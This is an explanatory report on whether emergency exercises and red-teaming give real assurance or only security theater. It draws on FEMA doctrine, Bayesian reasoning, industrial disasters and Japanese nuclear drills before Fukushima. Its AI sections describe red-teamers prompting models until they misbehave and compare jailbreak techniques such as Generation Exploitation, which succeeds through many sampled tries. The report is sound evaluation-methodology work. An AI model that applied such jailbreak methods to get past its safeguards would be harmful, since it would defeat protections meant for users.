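# Red-teaming and tabletop exercises as security theater

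## What exercises and red teams are for, and when they become theater

An exercise is a rehearsal or test of how people and systems respond to an invented event, such as a flood, a reactor accident or a cyberattack. A red team is a group assigned to act as an adversary and look for weaknesses in an organisation's plans or systems. Governments, hospitals, power companies and software firms use both, sometimes because they are required to. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act, for example, requires the main emergency responders to train and exercise, according to the guidance site Ready Scotland. Done well, exercises and red teams expose faults before a real emergency or attacker does. But they can also reassure people without finding anything, and critics then call them security theater, the security writer Bruce Schneier's phrase for measures that make people feel safer while doing little to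 make them safer.

### The main forms

Much of the American vocabulary for exercises comes from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) divides exercises into those that people talk through and those that they carry out. To see the difference, suppose a hospital wants to know how it would cope if its computer network failed at nine on a Monday morning, cutting off patient records, laboratory results and the pharmacy's ordering system.

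In a drill, people physically carry out the response. The nurses on one ward take out paper charts and send drug orders to the pharmacy by runner, while someone with a stopwatch compares the result with the hospital's own standard. (FEMA keeps the word for a single function in a single organisation. In ordinary use, and from here on, it also covers larger physical rehearsals such as an evacuation.)

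In a tabletop exercise at a hospital, the chief executive, the head of nursing and the head of IT sit in a meeting room. A facilitator tells them that the network has been down for four hours, and they discuss what they would do. The discussion might show that two managers each think the other has the authority to send ambulances elsewhere, but it will not show that the ward ran out of paper charts in March, because nobody has to use one. Participants describe what they would do without demonstrating it, which makes the results hard to measure, according to the trade journal Domestic Preparedness.

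A full-scale exercise brings in several organisations and moves real people and equipment in real time. Wards use paper records, ambulances drive to the neighbouring hospital, and volunteers play patients, carrying cards that list their symptoms. FEMA recognises an intermediate type, the functional exercise, in which command staff work in real time but ambulances usually move only in simulation.

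The hospital could also hire people to attack it. In a penetration test, as the University at Albany (2019) defines it, authorised evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways round the security features of an application, system or network. The hospital would get a list of the ways in. A red team would imitate a particular adversary, perhaps a gang that wants a ransom, and pursue its goal by any route the hospital had agreed to, including a phone call to a clerk. This would also show the hospital whether its staff noticed the attack. Under the official US definition, in the *red team* entry from NIST (the federal standards institute), the team shows both what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders.

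AI red-teaming tests an AI system. If the hospital planned to let a chatbot answer patients' questions during the outage, testers would try to make it recommend a dangerous dose or reveal another patient's records. They wouldn't learn anything about the paper charts.

### How the red team got from war games to AI

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier historians in tracing the key ideas of red-teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, when a red team modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a blue team represented the United States.

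The term "red team" then took on a broader meaning. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, a 2003 Pentagon advisory report, counted devil's advocates as red teams along with people who play the enemy. Britain's Cabinet Office distinguishes the two roles in its *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024). There, red teaming is organised challenge to the main group's proposals, and "playing red", one branch of it, is active opposition by someone who wants the main group's policy to fail. An organisation that reports having "red-teamed" its plan may therefore have faced either a critic or an opponent with a plan of their own, which are quite different challenges.

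Computer-security specialists adopted the term "red-teaming" for simulated attacks on networks. In the literature that Feffer and colleagues review, red-teaming means modelling an adversary and mapping the weaknesses that matter to that adversary, while penetration testing means actively searching a given system for vulnerabilities. The two overlap in practice, since red teams also carry out attacks under NIST's definition.

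AI developers borrowed the term "red-teaming" from computer security. CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a typical exercise in which testers learn what a model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy, until the model does it. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Military red teams had a blue team to beat, and a company's network has staff who may spot an intruder and respond. But CSET observes that most AI exercises cover a single model in isolation, so they may involve no defenders. The experts CSET brought together in December 2024 agreed that the field had no established best practices, and some practitioners dispute that AI red-teaming has to involve playing an adversary.

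### Who takes part, and in what order things happen

The players are the people whose response the exercise examines. Controllers reveal the scenario piece by piece and keep it moving. They also speak for everyone who is not there, so a nurse who calls "the ambulance service" reaches a controller in another room. Evaluators watch, take notes and compare what the players do with what the plan requires. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator does most of the controllers' work. If there is a red team, its members oppose the players or attack the system directly. FEMA also has a role called the trusted agent, a planner who knows the scenario and can keep it from the players.

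The Cabinet Office wants planners to set an exercise's objectives first and then write a scenario to serve them, and warns against fitting objectives to a scenario that somebody already likes. For a larger exercise, planners also write what FEMA calls a master scenario events list, a timeline of the messages and events that controllers will feed to the players (called "injects") and the actions the planners expect the players to take in response.

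As the cycle is designed, players then carry out the exercise and meet briefly right afterward to discuss what went well and badly. The evaluators' observations go into an after-action report, a written account of the findings and recommended changes. An accompanying improvement plan lists the corrective actions, who is responsible for each, and the deadlines. Somebody has to follow those actions to completion, and the results should shape the next exercise.

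In FEMA's system, if the players fail to take a key expected action, the controllers can prompt them directly or release a contingency inject, an extra message that gives them another opportunity. Suppose nobody on the hospital ward thinks to warn the pharmacy that orders will now arrive on paper. A controller posing as the pharmacist rings the ward to ask where the orders are, the nurses explain, and the exercise proceeds. Whether that phone call was good practice depends on what the exercise was for.

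### Practising, testing and showing

An organisation can run an exercise to practise a known response, to test whether the response works, or to show outsiders that it has one. UK government guidance on keeping organisations running through a disruption lists the purposes as validation, training and testing. *Preparedness Exercises 2.0* (Jackson and McKay, 2011) lists planning, coordination between agencies, public education, training and evaluation. Such lists rarely include reassuring outsiders as a separate purpose, but the Cabinet Office acknowledges that a demand for assurance, sometimes with an outside party doing the evaluation, can be a significant reason for an exercise.

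All three purposes are respectable. Nurses who have never used paper charts should practise with the instructions in front of them, and a practice session that everyone gets through has succeeded. The first principle of the Emergency Planning College (2016), a British government training body, is to train people before exercising the plan. Outsiders, such as people who live beside a chemical works, may also reasonably want to see that the sirens sound and that the fire crews know the way.

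These purposes require conflicting designs. The pharmacist's phone call is good teaching because it lets the nurses rehearse the rest of the procedure, but it ruins the test because the hospital can no longer find out whether they would have remembered without it, which was the one thing it needed to know. DisasterNet's *The Role of Competing Objectives in Exercise Design and Evaluation* says it is hard to say whether you can still report that you tested responders if you slowed the exercise down so they could learn their duties.

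People report it anyway, usually without intending to deceive. Exercises are expensive, so, as Jackson and McKay note, organisers often expect a single event to serve several aims. The paperwork then obscures the differences between events. Every form of exercise in FEMA's doctrine can end in an after-action report and improvement plan, and the word "validate" is used both for tabletop discussions of plans and for full-scale exercises with hundreds of people and vehicles. A board member or journalist who reads that the hospital "validated its network-outage plan" cannot tell whether staff carried out the plan or only discussed it.

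Jackson and McKay describe how people cite a successful exercise as a demonstration of preparedness, although it is often unclear what it demonstrated, or how much. CSET finds the same problem in AI. When a company announces that it will red-team a model for safety, it is promising to try to measure how safe the model is, but many listeners think it is promising that the model will be safe afterwards.

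### Security theater

Popik's *Security Theater* traces the phrase to Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* (2003). Schneier accepted there that a security measure should make people feel secure as well as protect them, but objected to measures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality", calling them "palliative at best". The phrase caught on as a description of airport screening after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

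Schneier later took a softer view of security theater. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a maternity ward where every newborn wore a radio tag that set off an alarm at the door. About 233 infants had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, out of some four million births a year, a risk of roughly 1 in 375,000. The infant mortality rate was 1 in 145. The tags were mostly there to calm the parents, and Schneier thought that was fine. When people feel less safe than they are, a cheap measure that reassures them brings their sense of the risk closer to the actual risk. Schneier said much the same of tamper-resistant seals on medicines, which a syringe can defeat, and of the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the September 11 attacks.

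Schneier's concession covers only fear that exceeds the danger, and he added that politicians and companies usually use theater instead to make people feel secure without the hard work of making them so. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, reports that someone in the audience at one of Schneier's talks objected that if the danger later grows, people will still feel secure and underestimate it. Schneier (2009) again argued against security theater in *Beyond Security Theater*, saying that feelings do matter after a terrorist attack, but that the way to make people feel secure is to act secure around them.

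The concession applies less well to exercises than to ankle tags. Tags comfort parents, who were not going to redesign the ward's security, but exercise reports go to the managers and regulators who decide whether to fund repairs. If a report falsely reassures them, the repairs do not happen. A useless exercise can therefore leave a hospital worse off by putting a false finding on record, while a useless tag leaves it roughly as safe as it was.

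Schneier's idea of security theater also fits exercises poorly because he was writing about countermeasures, such as locks and guards, that are supposed to stop an attack. An exercise can give people practice, but as a test it protects anyone only if somebody acts on the result. CSET says red-teaming does not improve security and only attempts to measure it. So it is no use asking whether an exercise by itself made anyone safer.

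### A working criterion

None of these works supplies a rule for telling a test from theater, so this report uses its own from here on. An exercise tests something only if failure was possible, someone would have noticed the failure, and the failure would have changed something.

If the ward sister knew the date of the hospital's drill, rehearsed on Sunday and stacked fresh charts by the door, the ward could hardly have failed. A scenario so mild that any response would do can have the same effect. Critics say this of the nuclear drills Japan held before the Fukushima accident of 2011. If the nurses could have failed but nobody timed the drug orders, a dangerous delay would have passed for success. And if the evaluator recorded that the orders took fifty minutes but sent the report to a manager with no budget and no duty to answer, the next real outage would bring the same delay.

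The last condition is the most open to dispute. A drill can reveal a problem whether or not anyone fixes it, so one could fairly call the fifty-minute drill a good test that management wasted. But the stricter sense of "test" is better suited to judging claims of protection, because organisations cite their exercises as a reason to feel safe, and patients are no safer if nobody acts on the findings.

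The criterion applies to one possible failure at a time. The hospital's tabletop may be a real test of who has authority over the ambulances without testing whether they start. Jackson and McKay make the general point that if the design of an exercise leaves out some way of failing, the absence of that failure from the results reflects the design and has little to do with the organisation. The criterion also doesn't count against an exercise meant only as practice or display. A demonstration, meaning an exercise whose good result is settled before it starts, becomes theater when somebody offers it as proof that the response works.

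A clean result does not settle whether an exercise was theater. The Cabinet Office tells planners that an exercise which shows a perfect plan suggests a wasted opportunity. That seems right as advice on where to spend the next exercise budget, but it goes too far as a verdict on the exercise. Jackson and McKay point out that a sound organisation may well get through realistic conditions without serious breakdown, and that this is still useful evidence about its performance. A hospital learns something from passing an exercise if it could have failed.

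## What a passed exercise proves, and why organisations accept weak proof

Suppose a hospital's managers do not know whether their wards would cope with a network outage, and then the hospital passes a drill. How much this should raise their confidence depends mostly on how often a hospital that could not cope would pass the same drill.

### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. In terms of odds, it is:

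odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a prepared hospital passes ÷ chance that an unprepared one passes)

In this invented example, the managers start out 50% confident that the hospital is prepared, which is odds of 1 to 1. They run a drill from a script that the staff have already seen, which 99% of prepared hospitals and 95% of unprepared ones would pass. A prepared hospital is only 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, times as likely to pass as an unprepared one, so a pass raises the managers' confidence to about 51%. If they instead ran an unannounced exercise that 90% of prepared hospitals and 30% of unprepared ones would pass, the ratio would be 3, and a pass would raise their confidence to 75%. The unannounced exercise fails more prepared hospitals than the scripted drill does, but a pass is much stronger evidence because far fewer unprepared hospitals pass.

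A failure in the scripted drill would be informative. Unprepared hospitals fail it five times as often as prepared ones, so a failure would lower the managers' confidence that their hospital is prepared from 50% to about 17%. But they would see a failure only 3% of the time, and a pass would barely change their confidence.

Repeating the scripted drill adds little evidence. Ten passes would raise confidence to only about 60%, and it would take 27 to match a single unannounced pass, even if an unprepared hospital's chance of passing each drill didn't depend on its earlier results. But repeats of one script aren't independent. Whatever got the unprepared hospital through in March, perhaps a mild scenario or a controller who always rings at the right moment, will still be there in September, and the staff will know the script better. If every hospital that passes the script once would go on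 passing it, ten passes provide no more evidence than one, and the managers' confidence stays at 51%. Practice may have made the nurses better at using paper charts, but the managers would need a different test to detect that.

Nobody knows these percentages for a real drill. A hospital could roughly estimate the important one, the chance that an untrained ward passes, by running the drill on a ward that has never had the training. If that ward passes comfortably, a pass by the trained wards means little.

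Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe an inspection that could barely tell good batteries from bad ones. GS Yuasa, which made the lithium-ion batteries for Boeing's 787 airliner, used a CT scanner to check every battery for debris and wrinkles inside the cells. It rejected fewer than one in a hundred. After two batteries failed in January 2013, one of them in flight, investigators found that the scanner's resolution settings were too coarse to show either defect. A battery with a wrinkled cell would have passed the scan as often as a sound one, so the ratio of their pass rates was about 1.

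### Clean runs and persistent attackers

Testers of an AI system can run far more trials than a hospital can, which lets them put an upper limit on how often the system might fail. Suppose they hold 300 conversations with the hospital's chatbot and it never recommends a dangerous dose. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For 300 conversations the limit is 1%, which would mean an average of ten dangerous answers for every thousand patients. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the 3/n rule, when n is more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication.

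An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and k at 100, this is 63%. So a chatbot that gets through 300 test conversations without a failure could still fail for most people who try a hundred times.

Both formulas assume that the trials are independent and that p is constant. The 3/n limit also assumes that the testers noticed every failure and sampled conversations at random from those the chatbot will have in use. Real attackers look for weak spots, build on attempts that nearly worked and share those that did, so a random sample with no failures puts no limit on their success. The formula for repeated attempts understates an attacker's chances if the attacker learns from each attempt. It overstates them if the 1% is an average over a few requests that always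 work and many that never do, because repeating a request that never works gains nothing.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, draw a more general reason for caution from software testing. Even a simple program has more paths through it than anyone can test. To infer its reliability from a sample, testers have to assume something about how errors are spread across the untested paths, and they cannot check that assumption. Spelda and Stritecky think the same is true of language models, so tests can support a prediction about a model's future answers but cannot guarantee that it will hold.

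### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Researchers often summarise red-teaming results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such rates often cannot support claims that one system is safer than another or that one attack is stronger than another. Their examples come from published studies of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

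In one study, a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation had a reported success rate of 89% against Meta's Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The established method produced one response to each harmful request. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, produced 392 responses to each request, and a second model chose the most promising one for the judge. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so much of the difference could come from the number of tries.

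Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment, taking 49 responses to each request at each of 49 settings. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random, because many requests went from having no chance to having a small chance on each try, which adds up over repeated tries. They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very random setting, and the model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests had scored 88%, although with a different judge.

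Some of those 160 requests were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found only one that a model clearly couldn't answer without violating OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were fine. The study still counted answers to harmless requests as successful attacks.

Judges make mistakes as well. On average, the measured rate is:

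measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of harmless responses it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

In one of the paper's worked examples, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, so their measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%. Something similar has happened in practice. Earlier researchers noticed that their judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error the judges rarely made with other models.

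Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two rates is meaningful only if the comparison has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Coherence means that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing, which rules out comparing the best of 392 tries with a single try. Validity means that each rate accurately measures its intended quantity. They recommend starting from a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, with what means, against what, and to what end. Their probabilistic version defines what counts as a success, a distribution of harmful requests from which to draw the tests, and the attacker's conditions, such as whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target system or has to use another model. Testers should then make sure that complying with each request would be harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

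These statistical requirements apply to claims about how often the hospital's chatbot fails, including claims based on a test that found no failures. A red team that gets the chatbot to recommend one dangerous dose has shown that the chatbot can make that mistake, however the team chose its questions.

### Plans and audits as reassurance

This arithmetic is simple, so managers and regulators probably don't accept weak passes only because they don't understand it. Several scholars have looked for other reasons, mostly by studying disasters.

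The sociologist Lee Clarke went to Alaska in July 1989, four months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, Clarke (1989) examined the response plan of Alyeska, the oil companies' pipeline consortium, which was mainly responsible for responding. The plan included a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels. In that scenario, the seas were below five feet, the wind was five knots, communications never failed, and only 5% of the oil remained in the environment. When the real spill came, Alyeska's crew had unloaded the barge meant to carry the floating barriers, and reloading it delayed its arrival by ten hours. There were 4,000 gallons of dispersant on hand, but an effective response would have needed nearly 500,000. By the third day the wind was 70 miles an hour.

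Clarke saw such plans as symbols that organisations use to signal to outsiders that they control something they may be unable to control. Clarke's 1999 book *Mission Improbable* extended the argument to about a dozen cases, including the US Postal Service's plan for operating after a nuclear war, and called the plans "fantasy documents". In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) highlights that planners make such documents plausible by treating a rare catastrophe as a bigger version of a familiar emergency. Electricity companies, for instance, based their plans for nuclear accidents on ones that had worked in natural disasters. An exercise that borrows its scenario from a fantasy document will tend to confirm it, since everyone at the table starts with the same optimistic assumptions.

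Clarke thought that regulators, courts, consultants and protest groups all helped shape these plans, and that executives did not simply concoct them to fool the public. Guillén complains that Clarke's book is inconsistent about whether fantasy documents are merely useless or make matters worse. He suspects they make matters worse, because people who trust a plan may neglect prevention. The Alaskan evidence fits this suspicion but does not prove it. Alyeska once had a team that worked only on oil spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the team other main duties. Clarke attributes the change to growing confidence in the whole system, and the plan may have been as much a result of that confidence as a cause of it.

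In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power described how inspection itself can become a form of reassurance. The book follows the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to public services such as hospitals and universities. Power argued that auditors often inspect an organisation's system for controlling its work because they can't easily inspect the work itself, and that organisations respond by producing records that auditors can check. An auditor of the hospital's exercises could confirm that the drill took place on time and that someone signed the report, but never learn that no ward could have failed. Power's argument is an interpretation of how institutions changed, so it explains how an empty check could satisfy everyone but doesn't show how common such checks are.

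### How people explain away bad results

Rae and Alexander call an individual safety check "probatively blind" if it gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. This excludes a check that convinces managers of a danger they then fail to fix, because the check did reveal the danger. They searched the official reports on four accidents and safety failures for checks that were supposed to reveal a problem but changed nobody's mind.

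In April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig tested whether cement had sealed an oil well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe and watching whether it stayed down. The pressure rose each time they ran the test, which was a sign that the seal had failed, but they decided that fluid around the pipe was squeezing it, which they called a "bladder effect". They then ran the test on a smaller pipe, where the pressure stayed low, and accepted that result although the drill pipe was still at high pressure. The well blew out, killing 11 people. When a team keeps testing until it gets a pass, a pass is equally likely whether or not the cement is sound, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule falls to 1, even if the test itself is a good one.

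Rae and Alexander think this happens because safety checks serve two purposes, finding out whether something is safe and showing other people that it is. On a big project, the second tends to displace the first. Managers set schedules assuming the checks will find nothing. When a check does find something, an analyst can blame either the project or the check, and blaming the check is much easier, especially if earlier reviews found no problem. Senior managers who care about safety can make this worse if they ask for reassurance. Rae and Alexander offer these causes as tentative hypotheses. They chose cases that had gone wrong, so they cannot say how often the same conditions lead to no harm, and they call for studies of ordinary operations.

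Standards can also slip over time without anyone deciding to lower them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA operated in the years before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and called this process the "normalisation of deviance". Once people come to treat a warning sign as routine, it no longer alarms them.

The loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 followed a similar pattern, as Rae and Alexander recount. NASA's design required that no debris come off the external fuel tank, but debris came off on the first flight. When foam from the tank later struck a shuttle's heat shield, NASA classed it as an anomaly that someone had to prove harmless before the next launch. Reviewers kept finding it harmless, and each finding became a reason for the next. Before the flight that preceded *Columbia*'s last, a report put the chance of losing no foam from the critical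 spot at 99%. The report left out several known losses and assumed that no foam was lost on flights where no loss had been recorded. Investigators later estimated the chance of foam loss at 10%.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes a broader "drift into failure", in which scarcity and competition influence many small decisions until an organisation is working close to the limit of what is safe, often without anyone noticing. Exercises could drift in the same way. If drug orders take fifty minutes in this year's drill and nobody is harmed, because volunteers are playing the patients, next year's evaluator may treat fifty minutes as normal. But drift is easy to see in hindsight, because most organisations make small compromises all the time and investigators connect them into a pattern only after an accident.

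### Red-teaming as a public act

Spelda and Stritecky apply a similar argument to AI companies. Governments and the public want guarantees that language models are safe, but the available methods of training and testing cannot provide them. Spelda and Stritecky argue that companies respond with speech acts, statements that do something by being made, as a promise does. A company admits that current methods have limits, announces research to overcome them, and points to its red-teaming as a sign that the work is under way. The red-teaming then supports a public image of responsible development whether or not it finds much.

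They argue that this affected policy. They read the inclusion of red-teaming in the 2023 US executive order, which the government rescinded in January 2025, as official acceptance that training and red-teaming were enough for safety. That reading goes further than their evidence, since a government can require a test without believing that passing it is sufficient. Their argument is also conceptual, with no data on whether the companies' statements reassured anyone. And a company may publicise its red-teaming to improve its image while its testers find serious flaws, so showing that the work reassures people doesn't show that it is empty.

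### Could it just be the cost?

A simpler explanation is that realistic exercises are expensive. They take nurses away from patients, and running them unannounced causes further problems. A hospital with little money might settle for a scripted drill even though it knows how little the drill proves.

Cost clearly matters, and Dekker's account of drift starts from it. But Clarke found greed an inadequate explanation for Alyeska's skimping on planning, because state regulators had approved the plan too. His argument is weakened by the fact that a thorough review would have cost the regulators money as well. The scenario is better evidence that Alyeska wasn't just saving money on planning, since assuming a forty-knot wind would have cost no more than assuming a five-knot one. Acting on the result would have been expensive, because a plan that failed on paper would have called for more barges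 and dispersant, or for an admission that nobody could clean up such a spill. Rae and Alexander similarly found in their cases that people put less effort into looking for problems when they have no time or money to fix them. Boeing's certification process was so laborious that finding a new fault in the battery would have undone approvals that had already cost a great deal.

Cost does not explain why people overrate the cheap test. The Deepwater Horizon crew had already paid for a test that could detect the leak, and then misread the result. A hospital that chose a scripted drill to save money would have no reason to tell its board that the drill had proved the wards ready, unless somebody wanted to hear that.

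Some weak measurements have causes other than the wish to reassure. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Stating the number of tries would take almost no effort. But people who invent jailbreaks have good reason to want a high rate, so careless counting in jailbreak research can make systems look less safe than they are.

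Cost alone does not seem to explain why organisations choose easy tests. A tabletop exercise costs about the same whether its scenario is harsh or mild, yet critics of Japan's nuclear industry say that a "safety myth" kept the industry's scenarios mild until 2011.

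## Choosing the scenario: Japanese nuclear drills before Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan's government and power companies assured the public that a severe accident would not happen at a Japanese nuclear plant, and many officials came to believe it. Critics call this belief the safety myth. It made emergency drills awkward, because rehearsing for an accident meant admitting that one could happen. Japan still held drills, and in October 2008 the prime minister took part in one about a loss of cooling at Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down less than two and a half years later.

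### What happened on 11 March 2011

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. This decay gives off 6 or 7% of the reactor's full heat at first and about 1% a few hours later. Water has to carry that heat away, and most of the pumps and valves that move the water need electricity. If cooling stops for long enough, the water boils off and the fuel overheats and melts. The hot metal around the fuel also reacts with steam to make hydrogen, which can explode.

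Three of the six reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant were running when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46, and all three shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of the emergency diesel generators. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), from the parliamentary commission known as NAIIC, gives the sequence. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost all power at once, and Unit 3 lost its last batteries before dawn on 13 March. Fuel damage began in Unit 1 on the first evening, in Unit 3 on 13 March and in Unit 2 on 14 March. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings.

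*Lessons From Fukushima* compares four major Japanese investigations. NAIIC ran one, the cabinet set up another, a private group led by the journalist Yoichi Funabashi ran a third, and TEPCO carried out its own.

### The national drills of 2008 and 2010

Japan passed a law requiring joint nuclear drills after a 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers. The government has since held a national drill in most years, with the prime minister taking part in his own role. *Japan prime minister Naoto Kan participates in nuclear drill*, an article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, described it as relatively unusual for a country to hold drills at such a high level every year.

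*FY2008 Nuclear Energy Disaster Prevention Drill* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2008) describes an exercise held in October 2008. In the scenario, the water supply equipment for Unit 3 of Fukushima Daiichi broke down, the emergency cooling systems also failed, and radioactive material escaped from the plant. The industry minister reported this to Prime Minister Taro Aso and proposed an emergency declaration. Aso issued it, told local governments to inform residents, and chaired a meeting of the emergency headquarters. He then held a video conference with the head of the local headquarters, the governor of Fukushima and the mayors of four nearby towns. Aso responded "quickly" to their requests for help and ordered the local headquarters to take the necessary steps.

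Two years later, with a different party in power, the drill moved to Unit 3 of the Hamaoka plant, on the coast south-west of Tokyo. *FY2010 Nuclear Energy Disaster Prevention Drill* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2010) describes a scenario in which the water supply broke down, cooling failed and radioactive material escaped. Prime Minister Naoto Kan received a proposal from the industry minister, issued a practice declaration, chaired a meeting and held a video conference with the governor and four mayors. Kan also responded quickly to their requests. Aso had told the 2008 meeting that "securing the safety of local residents should be the top priority", and Kan used almost the same sentence. Some of the resemblance may come from the translation, since the same office translated both speeches, but the two leaders were plainly following the same outline.

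The published scenario for the Hamaoka drill did not include an earthquake, even though one had triggered the automatic shutdown of two Hamaoka reactors in August 2009, fourteen months before the drill.

National and local governments and companies took part in both drills, but the Prime Minister's Office does not report how many people took part or how long either drill lasted. The earlier drills each took a day or two. The office's accounts end while the prime minister is still giving orders, so readers cannot tell from them whether the operators in the scenario restored the cooling.

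### Did the drills always succeed?

There is good evidence that the organisers of Japan's nuclear drills left the players little room to fail. Critics have said that the drills always ended in success, but these two accounts do not prove it, since they contain no verdict on how anyone performed.

In a study for the nuclear regulator on how to evaluate drills, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (2010), a government research body, reports that organisers of the national drill had until then given participants the scenario in advance. The agency explains that people in this type of drill act from the scenario and a set of prepared lines. That is useful for checking procedures and coordination but unsuited to building quick reactions. The drill was scripted, so nothing Aso or Kan decided could have made the imaginary accident worse. Officials could have got through it about as easily without knowing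 how to brief a prime minister.

The simulated emergency also had to end within the time scheduled for the drill. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2009) audited the country's nuclear emergency preparations and described the prefectures' main drills as covering the whole response, from the start of the accident until the disaster was under control. Shimane Prefecture (2009) scheduled its drill from 7 a.m. to 2 p.m., with some activities on other days.

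Even so, officials did find faults. In the 2006 national drill they tried planning an evacuation before the formal declaration of an emergency, and realised they had not decided when to tell the press about such plans. Before the national drill, they also ran an exercise in which working-level staff at the industry ministry and near the plant responded to a scenario they had not seen. Politicians then performed what was essentially a scripted version.

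The government knew what was wrong with scripted drills. By February 2008, its basic disaster plan (reprinted by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications) called for drills in which participants did not know the scenario or the starting time. The guidelines for the 2009 national drill warned against holding a drill only for show. That year the government set up a committee of outside experts to evaluate the whole drill. Previously, experts had watched the national government's part, while local governments and power companies had assessed their own parts.

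The Japan Atomic Energy Agency treated reassurance as a proper aim of drills. Its list of purposes includes showing residents that the authorities are taking suitable action, so that residents feel more secure, which it calls by the Japanese form of the word "demonstration". The national drill was meant to reassure residents, test the system and build practical skills, and the agency admitted that this mixture was hard to evaluate.

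### The earthquake that became snow

The clearest case of someone making a scenario milder comes from Niigata Prefecture, on the Sea of Japan coast. In 2007, an earthquake put all seven reactors at Niigata's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant out of operation. An earlier earthquake in the prefecture had led the government to cancel the 2004 national nuclear drill.

In 2010, Niigata Prefecture planned a drill that combined an earthquake with a nuclear accident. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator, advised against it, saying it would cause "unnecessary anxiety and misunderstanding" among residents. The prefecture replaced the earthquake with heavy snow. Funabashi and Kitazawa describe this in *Fukushima in review* (2012), their *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article on the findings of the private investigation.

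Snow was a reasonable choice because it blocks roads and makes an unheated shelter dangerous. The 2009 audit had also found that, of the seven prefectures it studied where heavy snow was likely, four had not practised for a winter accident. But snow, unlike an earthquake, does not usually damage the plant, the roads, the telephone network and the emergency headquarters all at once. Once the prefecture took the earthquake out of the scenario, it no longer had a reason to test whether the response could survive the event that caused the accident.

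In June 2009, NISA ran an in-house drill in which an earthquake struck at half past seven in the morning and staff had to find out what had happened at several nuclear sites. They knew that a drill was coming, but not when or what kind of disaster it would involve. The drill lasted about an hour and a half and covered only the first steps, up to preparing a public announcement. Still, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's account shows that the regulator was willing to surprise its own staff with an earthquake affecting more than one site. In Niigata, it discouraged practising such a scenario in front of the public.

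This fits Funabashi's account of the safety myth. In the Harvard Gazette's *Japan's mistakes* (2012), Funabashi blames complacent regulators and a reluctance to alarm people, and traces part of the problem to strong anti-nuclear feeling in Japan. Officials had promised absolute safety to win consent for the plants, and they found it hard to stage a realistic disaster without seeming to take that promise back. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, described a similar habit with safety rules. He told the Diet in 2012 that while standards elsewhere improved, "we wasted our time coming up with excuses" for not meeting them. Kingston's *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis* uses the remark to introduce a broader case against TEPCO and NISA.

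Much of this is testimony from after the disaster, when people had reason to simplify what they had believed before it. The Niigata episode is stronger evidence because the regulator gave its reason at the time, but it is a single case. There were also more mundane obstacles. After the Tokaimura accident, a government crisis-management office proposed better nuclear drills, emergency centres near the plants and work on robots. According to Chijiwa's *The crisis management system in the Kantei*, the government built the centres and dropped the other proposals.

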